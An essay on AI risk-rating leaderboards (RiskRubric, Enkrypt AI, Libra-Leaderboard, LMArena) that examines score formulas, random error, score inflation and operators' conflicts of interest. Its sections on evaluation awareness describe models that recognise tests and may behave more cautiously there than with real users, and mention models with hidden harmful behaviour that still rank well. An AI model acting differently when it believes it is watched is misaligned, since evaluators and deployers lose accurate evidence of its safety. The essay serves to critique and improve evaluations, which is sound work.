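Lakera's *Meta Llama 4 Scout Risk Report* gave Meta's model an overall score of 88.14, a weighted average across types of attack. Higher scores mean greater risk on Lakera's scale, so a reader used to RiskRubric could mistake 88.14 for a strong result. The model failed every test in three categories where the attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. It did best against attempts to extract information directly from its context, but still scored 55.7.

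Enkrypt AI publishes scores that run in both directions. Its risk score is the average attack success rate in five tests: bias, harmful content, toxicity, insecure code, and CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear formula then converts this score to a rating from 5 (safe) to 0 (risky):

rating = 5 − risk score ÷ 12.5

A risk score of 0 earns a 5, a score of 25 earns a 3, and a score of 62.5 earns a 0. Each point of the rating represents 12.5 percentage points of average attack success. A rating of 3 out of 5 means that a quarter of the attacks succeeded on average, though it may sound respectable. The formula makes it easier to recover the underlying rate from this rating than from a letter grade.

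The average can hide complete failure in one category here too. A model that failed every weapons test and passed all the others would have a risk score of 20 and a rating of 3.4.

Enkrypt AI also offers a weighted score based on OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. The first risk on the list has a weight of 10 and the last has a weight of 1, and each type of test gets the sum of the weights of the risks it matches. Bias matches two risks and gets 17. Insecure code matches three and gets 18, while harmful content, toxicity and weapons match one each and get 10. A model that failed every weapons test and no others would have a weighted risk score of 15, compared with 28 for one that failed every insecure-code test and no others. Weapons tests count for less because they match fewer entries on a list of software risks, not because weapons could do less harm.

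All these platforms use absolute scores, meaning that a model's score depends only on its own results. Robust Intelligence instead graded models in the AI Risk Database on a curve, comparing them with one another so that developers could easily find the best available. A curve also adjusts for hard tests, which lower every model's results.

A percentile rank doesn't measure how much risk a model carries. In the database's first results, a typical image classifier failed about 40% of the adversarial attacks and a typical text model about 14%, yet both would be at the 50th percentile of their groups. It also can't show whether models are getting safer, because the ranks would stay the same if every model halved its failure rate.

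A model's rank can also change when the model doesn't. Suppose a model does better than 60 of the 100 models in a database, and the operator then adds 100 very poor ones. The model now does better than 160 of the 200, so it moves from the 60th percentile to the 80th.

Absolute scores have a weaker version of the same problem, since they depend on the choice of tests. In Libra-Leaderboard's first release, the average score on a task ranged from 0.31 to 0.99, so replacing a few easy tasks with hard ones would have lowered every model's total. Absolute scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same set of tests, and it helps to publish each model's rank beside its score.

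### RiskRubric's first results

In September 2025, RiskRubric's composite scores ranged from 47 to 94, with a median of 81, and 54% of the models had an A or a B. Hugging Face described the results as polarised, with most models in the safer range, another group between 50 and 67, and few in between. It concluded that most models were strong, which is generous given that 46% received a C or worse.

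The figures cover only the 150 or so models that RiskRubric had graded, not the more than 500,000 on Hugging Face. The operator and the people making requests chose those models, presumably because companies wanted to use them. A typical fine-tuned copy with a few hundred downloads could be much worse.

Hugging Face's post did not list the grade boundaries, but its figures imply that a B started above 67 and no higher than 81. The post called the 50–67 band the "C/D range", which puts a B above 67. Half of the models scored 81 or more and slightly over half had an A or a B, so some models with a B must have scored below 81. A model with 75, the example threshold, could have received either a B or a C. Operators should print the boundaries beside the grades, because many readers will otherwise assume the ones they knew at school.

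The post also reported that models with strong defences against prompt injection almost always scored better on preventing harmful output. Hugging Face concluded that safety seemed to be a "byproduct" of good security. This is plausible to some extent, because if an attacker can't get a model to ignore its rules, the rules against harmful content are more likely to hold.

The two pillars also overlap, because the tests for both include adversarial prompts meant to get past a model's restrictions. A model that gives instructions for making a weapon after a jailbreak could lose marks in both. If the same judge rates both sets of replies, its mistakes will push the two scores in the same direction. The scores would therefore show some correlation even if security work had no effect on safety.

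The developer may be another common cause. A developer that spends heavily on training its models to refuse harmful requests probably also spends heavily on defending them. Li and colleagues found that models from the same organisation had more similar results across safety tasks than models from different ones. They assumed that models from one organisation share much of their training data, and suggested that this data might matter more than other factors. A model that refuses too readily would also do well on both pillars, and RiskRubric would not reveal this because it has no pillar for excessive refusals.

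The effect could even go in the other direction, with safety training making jailbreaks harder. But a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku led Libra-Leaderboard's first safety ranking but was poor at keeping its hidden instructions secret.

An experiment could separate these explanations better than a leaderboard can. A tester could add a defence against prompt injection to one model and change nothing else, then send it plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and have a different judge rate the replies. If safety were largely a by-product of security, the model should handle these requests better than before. Until someone does this for a range of models, developers shouldn't expect spending on security to make their models safe as well.

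If the correlation does come from a common cause, a single trait, such as a readiness to refuse, could count twice in the composite score. Security and safety together make up 40% of that score in version 1 and 36% in version 2.

RiskRubric's transparency pillar, as Sima described it, covers only what the developer publishes. Hugging Face's post claimed that stricter protections reduce transparency because unexplained refusals leave users unsure of a model's limits, but such refusals wouldn't lower this score. If well-defended models do score worse on transparency, the likelier reason is that many of them are closed models whose developers disclose little about training.

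### When chance changes the grade

Letter grades exaggerate small differences in scores. Suppose a B starts at 80 and the security score is 100 minus the attack success rate. A model with a true attack success rate of 10% should score 90 for security, and its other pillars bring its version 1 composite to 80.5, just enough for a B.

The scanner sends the model 200 independent adversarial prompts. On average 20 will succeed, but if 25 or more succeed by chance, the security score falls below 88, the composite falls below 80, and the model gets a C. This would happen about one time in seven. If the privacy and safety scores also depended on 200 prompts each, with the same true failure rate, the chance of a C would rise to about one in four.

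Reworded prompts add to the uncertainty. If the 200 prompts were rewordings of only 20 distinct requests, the interval for the success rate would widen to between 2.8% and 30%, and the composite could be anywhere from 75.5 to 82.3.

Averaging at least dampens these errors. A four-point error in security moves the version 1 composite by one point, but it moves a worst-pillar score by all four if security is the lowest pillar. Minimum scores are also sensitive to error. If a model just above the minimum on all six pillars had a 10% chance of failing each one through bad luck, and the errors were independent, it would fail at least one 47% of the time. Methods that expose a weak pillar therefore need more prompts per pillar than a weighted mean does.

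These errors matter because companies act on the results, so a few unlucky prompts could change how a company treats a model. Gal Moyal of Noma Security told ReversingLabs that teams could use A-rated models for highly sensitive applications, and C-rated ones with extra controls for less risky work. The launch post's author wrote in a reply on Hugging Face that several companies automatically fast-track models above a set score, and review those below it further or restrict their use.

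An operator can reduce the damage by publishing the range with the grade, such as "B, 79 to 81, could be a C". RiskRubric version 2's confidence index can't be used for this, because it counts scanners, not prompts. The operator can also run more prompts on any model near a boundary before publishing a grade. It should retest models on both sides of the boundary, because retesting only those that narrowly missed a B would give them a second chance and push grades up over time.

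## How a score can be inflated, and what platforms do about it

Random error can raise or lower a score, but other errors tend to make a model look safer than it is. The model may have been trained on the test questions, or its developer may have tested several versions and published only the best result. Some models also detect when they are being tested and behave more cautiously than they would with a customer.

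### Training on the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train on text from the web and researchers publish their tests there. If the training data pairs a test's harmful requests with refusals, the model can learn to refuse those requests but still answer them when they are reworded.

An operator can look for contamination by writing new prompts of the same kind and comparing the results. Suppose a model fails on 2 of 200 published prompts and 20 of 200 new ones. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a gap, but the new prompts might be harder. To find out, the operator can give both sets to older models that can't have trained on the original test because they were released before it. If the older models fail about equally often on both sets, contamination is the more likely explanation.

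Keeping the questions secret makes them harder to train on, but it also makes the test harder to check. Outsiders who can read the prompts can repeat the test and find faults in it, such as the request for dating-app tips that Chouldechova and colleagues found among supposedly harmful prompts. Most leaderboards use public test data. In the list that Suri and colleagues compiled, 17 of 24 entries did, including eight of the nine that ranked models by a standard test and accepted submissions.

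Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, suggest private tests, gated tests (which people need approval to see) or tests with constantly refreshed content. One leaderboard they describe, Stanford's MedHELM, ranks models on medical tasks using 35 benchmarks, of which 14 are public, 7 are gated and 14 are private. MedHELM also chooses the models itself, which prevents repeated submissions but, as Sayed and Schuldt point out, can make it hard for smaller labs to get recognition.

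Keeping test prompts secret works less well for closed models, because the operator has to send the prompts to the developer, who can record them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this problem on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous models' replies and vote for the better one. Developers who served their own models through an API could collect every prompt the site sent them. After one round of testing, the developers of closed models may therefore be the only outsiders who know what is in a "private" test.

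The same paper measured how much such data can help. The researchers fine-tuned models on mixtures containing different amounts of Chatbot Arena data, then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts for which a language model scores the answers. The win rate was 23.5% with no arena data and 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Performance on other tasks improved little.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the result is not reliable evidence about scores on the arena itself. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to most risk platforms, because they use automated judges too. On such a platform, a developer could raise its score a lot by training on prompts that resemble the test, even without the exact questions.

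LibrAI planned to keep each quarter's Libra-Leaderboard questions secret until the next round began, then release them, which would let outsiders check each round a few months later. In December 2024, Li and colleagues announced that each round would use only a sample of the safety datasets, so developers wouldn't know which ones to prepare for. It is unclear whether LibrAI has kept to the quarterly schedule. Readers can check the date of the latest round and whether the earlier questions are available.

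Even if LibrAI keeps to the rotation, a developer could prepare for almost any sample by training on all the published datasets. LibrAI created only ten of the original 57, and most of the others probably came from published research. Rotation also changes the set of tests, so LibrAI would have to retest every listed model each quarter to keep its ranking fair. This would cost money and would be impossible for closed models that their developers have withdrawn.

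### Publishing the best of several attempts

A developer can also get a better score just by testing more often. Suppose it has ten equally safe versions of a model, and chance makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of results fall within 2 points of the true score. A security score based on 200 independent prompts would vary by roughly this much if the true failure rate were 10%. If the developer tests all ten versions and publishes only the best result, the published score will be about 3 points too high on average.

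| Equally good versions tested | Average error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.1 points |
| 3 | +1.7 points |
| 10 | +3.1 points |
| 27 | +4.0 points |
| 50 | +4.5 points |

Letter grades can make the effect larger. If a model just below the cutoff for a B has a one-in-seven chance of getting a B by luck, ten independent attempts will produce at least one B about 79% of the time.

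*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that developers tested many versions privately on Chatbot Arena and could choose which score to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the same period. The researchers found no private models from academic labs. Private testing also gave developers more data. When the researchers ran three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

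To see how much scores could vary, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them in the ranking. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. It estimated that testing 50 versions would raise the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It also said any developer could test private versions under a policy it had published in March 2024.

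LMArena had good reason to question the size of the effect. It says the paper's simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

But a developer who picks the best of several scores takes advantage of that ordinary noise. The identical copies had margins of about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would therefore score about 20 points too high on average. New votes would gradually correct the error, as LMArena says, but a risk platform that tests a model once on 200 prompts gets no new data, so the inflated score stays up until the next test.

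LMArena also argued that any substantial gain has to come from a better model. When versions really differ, the highest scorer may be better at pleasing the arena's voters, but it may not be better for other purposes, and it may not be the version customers get. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. A published record of the exact version tested would make such a substitution easier to spot.

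After the dispute, LMArena (2025) published a policy in May that still allows developers to test several unreleased versions. If a developer tests more than ten in parallel, LMArena marks the released model's score "provisional" until it has collected 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to list retired models publicly and release all the votes behind the ranking. The label is easy to apply, but developers can avoid it by testing no more than ten versions in parallel.

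*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended stricter rules, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private versions, such as three. In the example above, a limit of three would reduce the average error from 3.1 points to 1.7. Developers could still practise elsewhere. LibrAI's code, for instance, lets a developer with an access key test 50 versions privately and choose one to put forward. The official test therefore needs prompts that the developer didn't use to choose that version.

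### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than those companies' older ones.

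Safety tests were easy to recognise. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified at least 90% of the transcripts from StrongREJECT, a common jailbreak test, as tests, no matter how the researchers phrased the question. But in another experiment in *EvalDetectBench*, six models also mislabelled about half of a set of real transcripts as tests. The researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often a model would think about being tested without being asked, or whether it would then behave differently.

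Small open models are worse at recognizing tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714 on the same scale, compared with 0.819 for people, and models with two billion parameters (adjustable weights) or fewer were close to guessing. Test recognition is therefore a bigger concern for an operator grading the latest Claude or Gemini than for one grading a tiny model that handles appointments.

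Some models mention in their reasoning or replies that they might be in a test. According to *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 10–15% of behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) describes a comparison of two versions of the open model OLMo. The later version, which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. Such counts miss models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

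The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more often and got higher safety scores. The requests that look most like tests may also be the most obviously harmful, which could explain this pattern. But the paper also cites experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test recognition changed the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, however, concluded in 2026 that evaluation awareness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

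Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the researchers added a note saying that a grader would assess the response. It fell to 12.2% when the note said the situation was real, so the first drop may not be specific to being tested. Calling the situation hypothetical made almost no difference on average, though it raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

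An experiment by Nayan and colleagues shows that a model's beliefs about its situation can affect its score. They concluded that test results give an overly optimistic picture of safety, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary tests make most models look safer than they are. If ordinary tests had that effect, telling the models that the situation was real should have raised compliance.

Recognising a test can even make a model look less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes how a model may comply more readily with a harmful request that seems to have no real consequences. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries.

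An operator can't correct for models recognizing that they are being tested by subtracting a few points from every score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Short, standard prompts are probably the most exposed to this problem. A clinic's appointments assistant normally receives names, dates and half-finished questions, so a request for bomb-making instructions with no earlier conversation looks like an attack or a test. Well-known jailbreaks are even easier to recognise. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the same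 requests without them. Those models may have learned to treat the wording of known jailbreaks as a warning sign, and could still be vulnerable to an attack with unfamiliar wording.

Recognising an attack is useful, though, if the model would also recognise one from a real attacker. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about Beam, a model that sometimes stated that a user was attempting a jailbreak. The problem is a model that refuses because it thinks an examiner is watching but would help a real attacker who sent the same message.

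The Beam report compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. Beam's rates were similar, except in the jailbreak tests. A platform rarely has access to a company's customer conversations, but it could run the same check with public collections of real chats. If the model mentions tests much more often during the safety test, the operator should make the prompts more realistic.

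Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to an open-source tool that tests models in simulated conversations, added measures to make its scenarios more realistic. A platform operator could similarly place a harmful request late in a believable conversation with a clinic's AI assistant. Such tests take longer to write and run than a list of harmful requests, so the same budget covers fewer of them.

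Platforms could also examine or alter a model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used 16 pairs of prompts to find a signal that separated tests from ordinary use in six open models. Changing that signal partly controlled how much the models talked about being tested. Operators could try this on open models, but not on closed models they can reach only through an API. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need this deeper access. Most risk platforms would have to negotiate it with each developer.

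Concealed behaviour can defeat a leaderboard too, since Suri and colleagues showed in 2025 that models with hidden harmful behaviour can still rank well.

### Whether varied prompts prevent gaming

In the ReversingLabs article on RiskRubric, John Carberry of Xcape warned that developers might optimise models for a high score without fixing the underlying weaknesses. The article suggested that RiskRubric's red-teaming would make this difficult because, according to Gal Moyal, it uses many varied prompts.

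If the scanner writes new prompts for every test, a developer gains little from training a model to memorise the old ones. New prompts protect less well against training on similar ones, because software that generates thousands of attacks may keep reusing the same phrases and tricks. The developer of a closed model could record a few months of tests and train on the patterns. This would make the model safer if it then resisted other people's attacks as well, but would inflate the score if it resisted only RiskRubric's.

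The separate scanners planned for version 2 could help distinguish these cases. A model that scored 90 with a scanner that had tested it many times and 70 with one that had never tested it would deserve a closer look, although the scanners might also differ in difficulty. The operator would need to publish the score from each scanner, because an average of 80 would hide the gap.

Varied prompts don't prevent selective submission. Using a different set for each version adds some random variation to the scores, which gives a developer a wider range to choose from. Varied prompts may not prevent test recognition either, since a thousand different requests for malware can all look like tests.

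According to Moyal, RiskRubric repeats its tests each month and also scans new versions when they come out. These retests probably counter selective submission better than the variety of prompts does, because a lucky score is unlikely to recur. But a developer can predict both kinds of retest and prepare for them.

### Rules an operator can adopt

An operator could accept at most three versions of a model from one developer each quarter. It should count closely related models toward the same limit, because a developer could otherwise evade it by using new names or accounts. The limit would sometimes delay a developer who had fixed a real fault, so the operator could allow an extra submission if the developer explains what it changed.

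The operator should also publish every attempt and refuse to remove a result after the developer has seen it. If ten nearly identical versions scored between 77 and 83, readers could see that the 83 was probably luck. Developers may not want to reveal unreleased models, so the operator can list those attempts under code names and link them to the model when it is released.

The official score should come from prompts the developer hasn't seen. After each round, the operator can release those prompts, except any that would help real attackers, and write new ones for the next. It can also reuse a small set of prompts in every round to check whether the new ones are harder. If models do as well as before on the reused prompts but worse on the new ones, the new ones may be harder, or developers may have trained on the reused ones. Retesting an older open model whose weights haven't changed would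 help show which explanation is right.

Finally, the operator should retest some models without warning. For a closed model, it could use an ordinary customer account, if the terms of service allow it, so that the developer can't easily pick out the test traffic. The new score should replace the old one even if it is lower. In the example of ten equally safe versions, the best first score was about 3 points too high on average. Replacing it with a new score for that version would remove this error on average, while averaging the two would remove only half of it.

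## Checking who runs the tests, who pays and who can object

Rules against inflated scores restrain developers, but the platform's operator can usually change or ignore those rules. The operator could, for example, withhold a funder's bad score or refuse to correct an unfair score given to that funder's rival. Outsiders would rarely see this, but they can find out who would gain from a distorted score and whether anyone could stop it.

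### How to examine an operator

Most of the evidence is in the platform's method paper, its announcements and the websites of the companies involved. A reader can go through these sources with five questions in mind.

| Question | What to look for | What should worry a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the method? | The authors of the method paper, and whoever approves changes | An author's company sells products that the grades affect |
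| Who runs the tests? | The owner of the scanner and the judge | The same company wrote the method, and nobody else repeats its tests |
| Who pays? | The operator's funders and the testing companies' customers | A graded developer is a funder or customer, and the report card doesn't mention it |
| Who can object? | A written appeal process, and the people who decide | The company that ran the test also decides the appeal |
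| Who can see the raw results? | Access to the prompts, replies and verdicts behind a grade | Only the operator has access |

A worrying answer suggests how the grades might be biased, though it doesn't prove that they are wrong. For example, a company that sells protection against attacks gains when models look unsafe, while one that sells assessments to developers gains when its customers' models look safe.

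### Who writes RiskRubric's method and runs its tests

CSA leads RiskRubric, but companies that sell AI security products did much of the work on version 1. Harmonic Security credited Noma Security with the red-teaming and the risk taxonomy (the list of risks to look for), and Haize Labs with the infrastructure. Noma therefore helped define the risks and then tested for them with its own software. Harmonic sells protection for the sensitive data that companies put into AI tools, so managers alarmed by a model's privacy grade might become its customers.

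The free grades also bring publicity. In a comment under the Hugging Face launch post, its author invited readers to a question session on Noma's website.

None of this shows that the partners gave models unfairly low grades. More than half of the first 150 or so models got an A or a B, which would be odd if the partners were trying to frighten buyers. Companies that attack models professionally are also an obvious choice to design the attacks.

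The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) named none of the three companies as a scanner partner for version 2. Neither its press release nor Catteddu's post mentions whether Noma's scanner will continue. If it doesn't, a model's version 2 grade will come from different tests as well as different pillar weights.

Two of the three new partners, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk, sell AI security products and helped write the method. PointGuard AI worked on the indicators for MCP servers in Appendix A of the version 2 concept paper. It has been testing more than 20,000 public MCP servers and plans to add its data to RiskRubric. That experience is useful, but a company that already has a scanner may favour indicators its scanner can measure. For example, software can find a password left in a server's code much more easily than it can detect a tool that misuses its permissions once a month.

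Tumeryk has the most overlapping roles. According to CIO Influence's *Tumeryk Partners with Cloud Security Alliance, Co-Authors Industry AI Risk Framework*, Tumeryk's chief executive, Rohit Valia, co-authored the concept paper and worked on the scoring method. Tumeryk's scanner will produce RiskRubric scores, and the company has opened a trial version of an assessment service for AI developers, technology vendors, other companies and regulators. SecurityWeek's *New AI Security Tool Helps Organizations Set Trust Zones for Gen-AI Models* describes another Tumeryk product, which controls how a company's models respond to users. Tumeryk could therefore help write a test, use it to grade a model, work for the model's developer, and sell the model's users a fix for the faults it found.

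The official role is itself commercially valuable. Tarre (2026) noted in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* that it gives Tumeryk a formal place in a market where sellers are trying to stand out.

Tumeryk's "RiskRubric-aligned" evaluations could also confuse buyers. A developer could order one privately and quote the result in its advertising, but that result isn't necessarily a grade that CSA has published, even if it follows the RiskRubric method. Tumeryk also has its own AI Trust Score, which comes from a proprietary algorithm, according to Intellyx's short analyst brief *Tumeryk*. A buyer who sees a score from Tumeryk should ask which kind it is and look for the model on RiskRubric itself.

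The third partner, Deloitte Italy, is a consulting firm. Deloitte's profile of its AI security leader, *Rafy Meghnagi*, describes work helping organisations assess, test and protect AI systems. The firm's conflicts of interest are more likely to come from its clients than from a product of its own.

### Who pays

CSA is a non-profit with no shareholders, but it still needs income. It sells training courses and certificate exams, and it has corporate members. RiskRubric is now part of the CSAI Foundation's work. CSA launched the foundation, also a non-profit, to focus on AI security and safety.

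In August 2026, the CSAI Foundation welcomed Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler, which all sell security or data-protection products, as "Vanguard members". Rubrik is also the lead benefactor of a new centre that studies how to protect and recover data and systems as AI agents come into use. The foundation invites AI developers to become benefactors too, and people from leading AI labs sit on its executive advisory committee. A developer could therefore help fund or advise the organisation that governs how its models are graded.

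Rubrik's support is for a separate programme, and there is no sign that any funder has influenced a RiskRubric grade. Still, the arrangement raises the question of who funds RiskRubric itself, and whether the scanner partners are paid or work for the publicity. CSA could answer both questions by publishing a short list of funders and amounts. It could also note on a model's report card if the developer is a benefactor.

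### CSA's five conditions for scanners

Catteddu's post sets five conditions for a version 2 scanner:

- It measures the full set of indicators for at least one type of service: models, MCP servers or agents.
- Its operator keeps the raw test material for audit.
- Its operator declares which version of the RiskRubric method it uses.
- Its operator discloses when it is scoring its own products or those of an affiliated organisation.
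- It gives stable scores when it retests the same target, within reasonable bounds.

The fourth condition deals with conflicts of interest but leaves out customers. Suppose a developer pays a scanner company for a private assessment in March, and the same company produces the developer's public RiskRubric score in May. As Catteddu words the condition, the company would not have to disclose anything, because the model is neither its own product nor an affiliate's. CSA could close this gap by requiring scanner companies to name any graded developer that has paid them in the past two years.

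The condition also allows a company to score its own product if it discloses this. The disclosure helps readers who open the full report, but those who see only the grade on a leaderboard will miss it. CSA could publish such scores separately and leave them out of the average.

Catteddu compares the scanner scheme to financial auditing and other kinds of independent checking, but financial auditors work under stricter rules. US law, for instance, bars them from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, because an auditor who depends on a client for other work may hesitate to criticise its accounts.

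The audit condition requires companies to keep evidence but doesn't name an auditor. If nobody asks for it, the condition will do little to prevent mistakes. Each quarter, CSA could pick a random sample of scores, have reviewers from outside the scanner company read the transcripts, and publish how many verdicts the reviewers would change.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) introduces "governance structures" for the scheme, according to its summary. Neither the summary nor Catteddu's post mentions customers or appeals. Anyone can download the paper without an account, and a developer or buyer can check it for rules on customers and appeals, and for who will do the audits.

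### What several scanners add

Catteddu's main argument for using several scanners is that no single evaluator can foresee every way a system might fail. One company may know a lot about jailbreaks but little about leaks of personal data. If a platform relied on a single scanner, a fault in that scanner would also affect every grade. One company can also test only a limited number of models.

Averaging several scores can also reduce error. Suppose each scanner's score has a typical error (standard deviation) of 5 points. If the errors are uncorrelated, meaning that one scanner's error doesn't help predict another's, the average of three scores has a typical error of 2.9 points, which is 42% lower.

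Real scanners will probably share some mistakes, because they may use the same well-known jailbreaks or the same language model as a judge. For n scanners that are equally accurate, with a correlation of r between the errors of any two, the formula is:

error of the average = error of one scanner × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

With three scanners and a correlation of 0.6, the typical error falls only 14%, from 5 points to 4.3. Adding more scanners of the same kind helps very little.

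| Scanners | Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 0 | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 0 | 2.9 points |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 0.6 | 4.0 points |

Two scanners with unrelated errors are therefore better than ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. RiskRubric's confidence index would be higher for the ten, because it depends on the number of distinct scanners. It could also count two companies as separate scanners when they license the same testing engine, unless CSA checks for this.

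A common method makes scores from different scanners easier to compare, but scanners with more in common are more likely to make the same mistakes. As a reasonable compromise, CSA could require the same indicators while encouraging different attacks and judges.

The index also doesn't reflect how closely the scanners agree. Suppose three scanners give one model 79, 80 and 81, and give another 60, 85 and 95. Both models average 80 across three scanners, but a buyer should be much less sure about the second. Publishing the individual scores, or at least the highest and lowest, would show the difference.

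Averaging scores that disagree may hide the most important result. The scanner that gave 60 may have found an attack that the other two didn't try. If a judge has correctly recorded a successful attack, the weakness exists even if the other scanners didn't find it. The operator should therefore read the transcripts behind an unusually low score before averaging it with the rest.

Judges can also agree almost unanimously on a wrong verdict, as they sometimes did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. CSA could measure how often this happens by giving every scanner's judge the same few hundred human-labelled replies and counting the mistakes the judges share. Comparing the scanners' scores across many models wouldn't show this, because some models really are safer than others, so the scores would rise and fall together even if the errors were unrelated.

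Some scanners may also give lower scores than others to the same models. Suppose the difference between two scanners is 8 points. A model tested only by the higher-scoring scanner might have an 80, and its average would fall to 76 once the other scanner tested it. The confidence index would rise at the same time, so readers might reasonably conclude that better evidence had revealed a less safe model, when only the mix of scanners had changed. CSA could prevent this by having every new scanner test a common set of models first and adjusting for the difference.

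### Who can object to a grade

Developers will challenge grades that lose them customers. Rosario Mastrogiacomo of Sphere Technology Solutions told ReversingLabs that disputes were inevitable once rankings became influential, and that RiskRubric's credibility would depend on its transparency and its "resilience to pressure". A platform with no appeal process would still receive complaints, but it would handle them in private emails, where a large developer probably has more influence than a small one.

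Companies that rate other firms' cybersecurity have dealt with this problem for longer. Bitsight's Policy Review Board governs the company's rating algorithm and rules on appeals about data and method. Bitsight's *Policy Review Board Case Summaries* describes the process as open to every organisation that the company rates. In one published case, the board decided that Bitsight should stop recording a security incident when an organisation asked it to remove findings connected with an out-of-date internet address. The board made this change as part of a continuing review of existing policy, so it can change the general rules as well as rule on appeals.

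SecurityScorecard, another ratings company, follows principles for fair ratings that the US Chamber of Commerce was involved in. The principles include a right to dispute, correct and appeal a rating, and they require that users can verify the findings. If SecurityScorecard finds a fault in a company's email settings, for example, it shows the fault, the web domain where it appeared and the date it was last seen.

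An appeals board run by the rating company is only a partial safeguard, because a commercial firm is still judging complaints about its own product. The published cases help because outsiders can see whether similar complaints get similar answers.

An AI risk platform could do the same with transcripts. It could show the developer each reply that the judge counted as a failure, allow two weeks for objections, and have someone outside the scanner company rule on them. It would then publish the decision and keep the old score visible beside the new one. Any retest would need new prompts, since the developer would have seen the old ones.

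Appeals can add bias. Suppose two models each fail 5% of the time. Under the fairly good judge in the earlier example, which catches 90% of real failures, both would have a measured failure rate of 9.25%. If one developer successfully challenges every false alarm, its rate falls to 4.5%, while the other's stays at 9.25%. The gap would exist only because one developer had the staff to read transcripts and file objections.

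The operator can avoid this by using appeals to find faults in the judge and then correcting every model's score for those faults. It should also let buyers and researchers object. Developers have no reason to report failures that the judge missed, so a process open only to them would tend to push scores up.

### Who can see the raw results

When RiskRubric launched in August 2025, anyone could browse its core ratings for free and download one-page report cards. The test logs were to come later, as was the full data that Sima promised to enterprise users. In September, Reavis announced a methodology white paper that explains how the scanner collects evidence and how the indicators combine into scores. The Hugging Face post also linked to a sheet of results that would be updated. It is unclear whether the logs and full data have since become available.

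A report card shows readers the grade but not whether the judge made a mistake. A log would show individual replies, so a developer could point out a harmless one that the judge had marked down. The full data would let someone else recalculate the score or try another judge on the same replies.

Restricting the full data to enterprise users would exclude many of the people most likely to find errors, such as academics and small developers. There are good reasons to limit access to working attacks, but a paying customer isn't necessarily safer than a university researcher. An operator could instead give each developer the full results for its own models and let approved researchers see the rest.

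### A university lab and a start-up

The same questions apply to the university lab behind AI Secure and to the start-up behind Libra-Leaderboard.

| Question | AI Secure | Libra-Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the method? | The Secure Learning Lab, with researchers from other universities, Microsoft and the Center for AI Safety | LibrAI, which created 10 of the first 57 datasets |
| Who runs the tests? | The lab | LibrAI, which also hosts most of the judges |
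| Who pays? | A university lab, which typically depends on research grants | A start-up with support from MBZUAI's business incubator |
| Who can object? | No formal appeal process described at launch | No formal appeal process described at launch |
| Who can see the raw results? | The DecodingTrust tests are public, so others can run them on open models | LibrAI planned to release each round's questions when the next round began |

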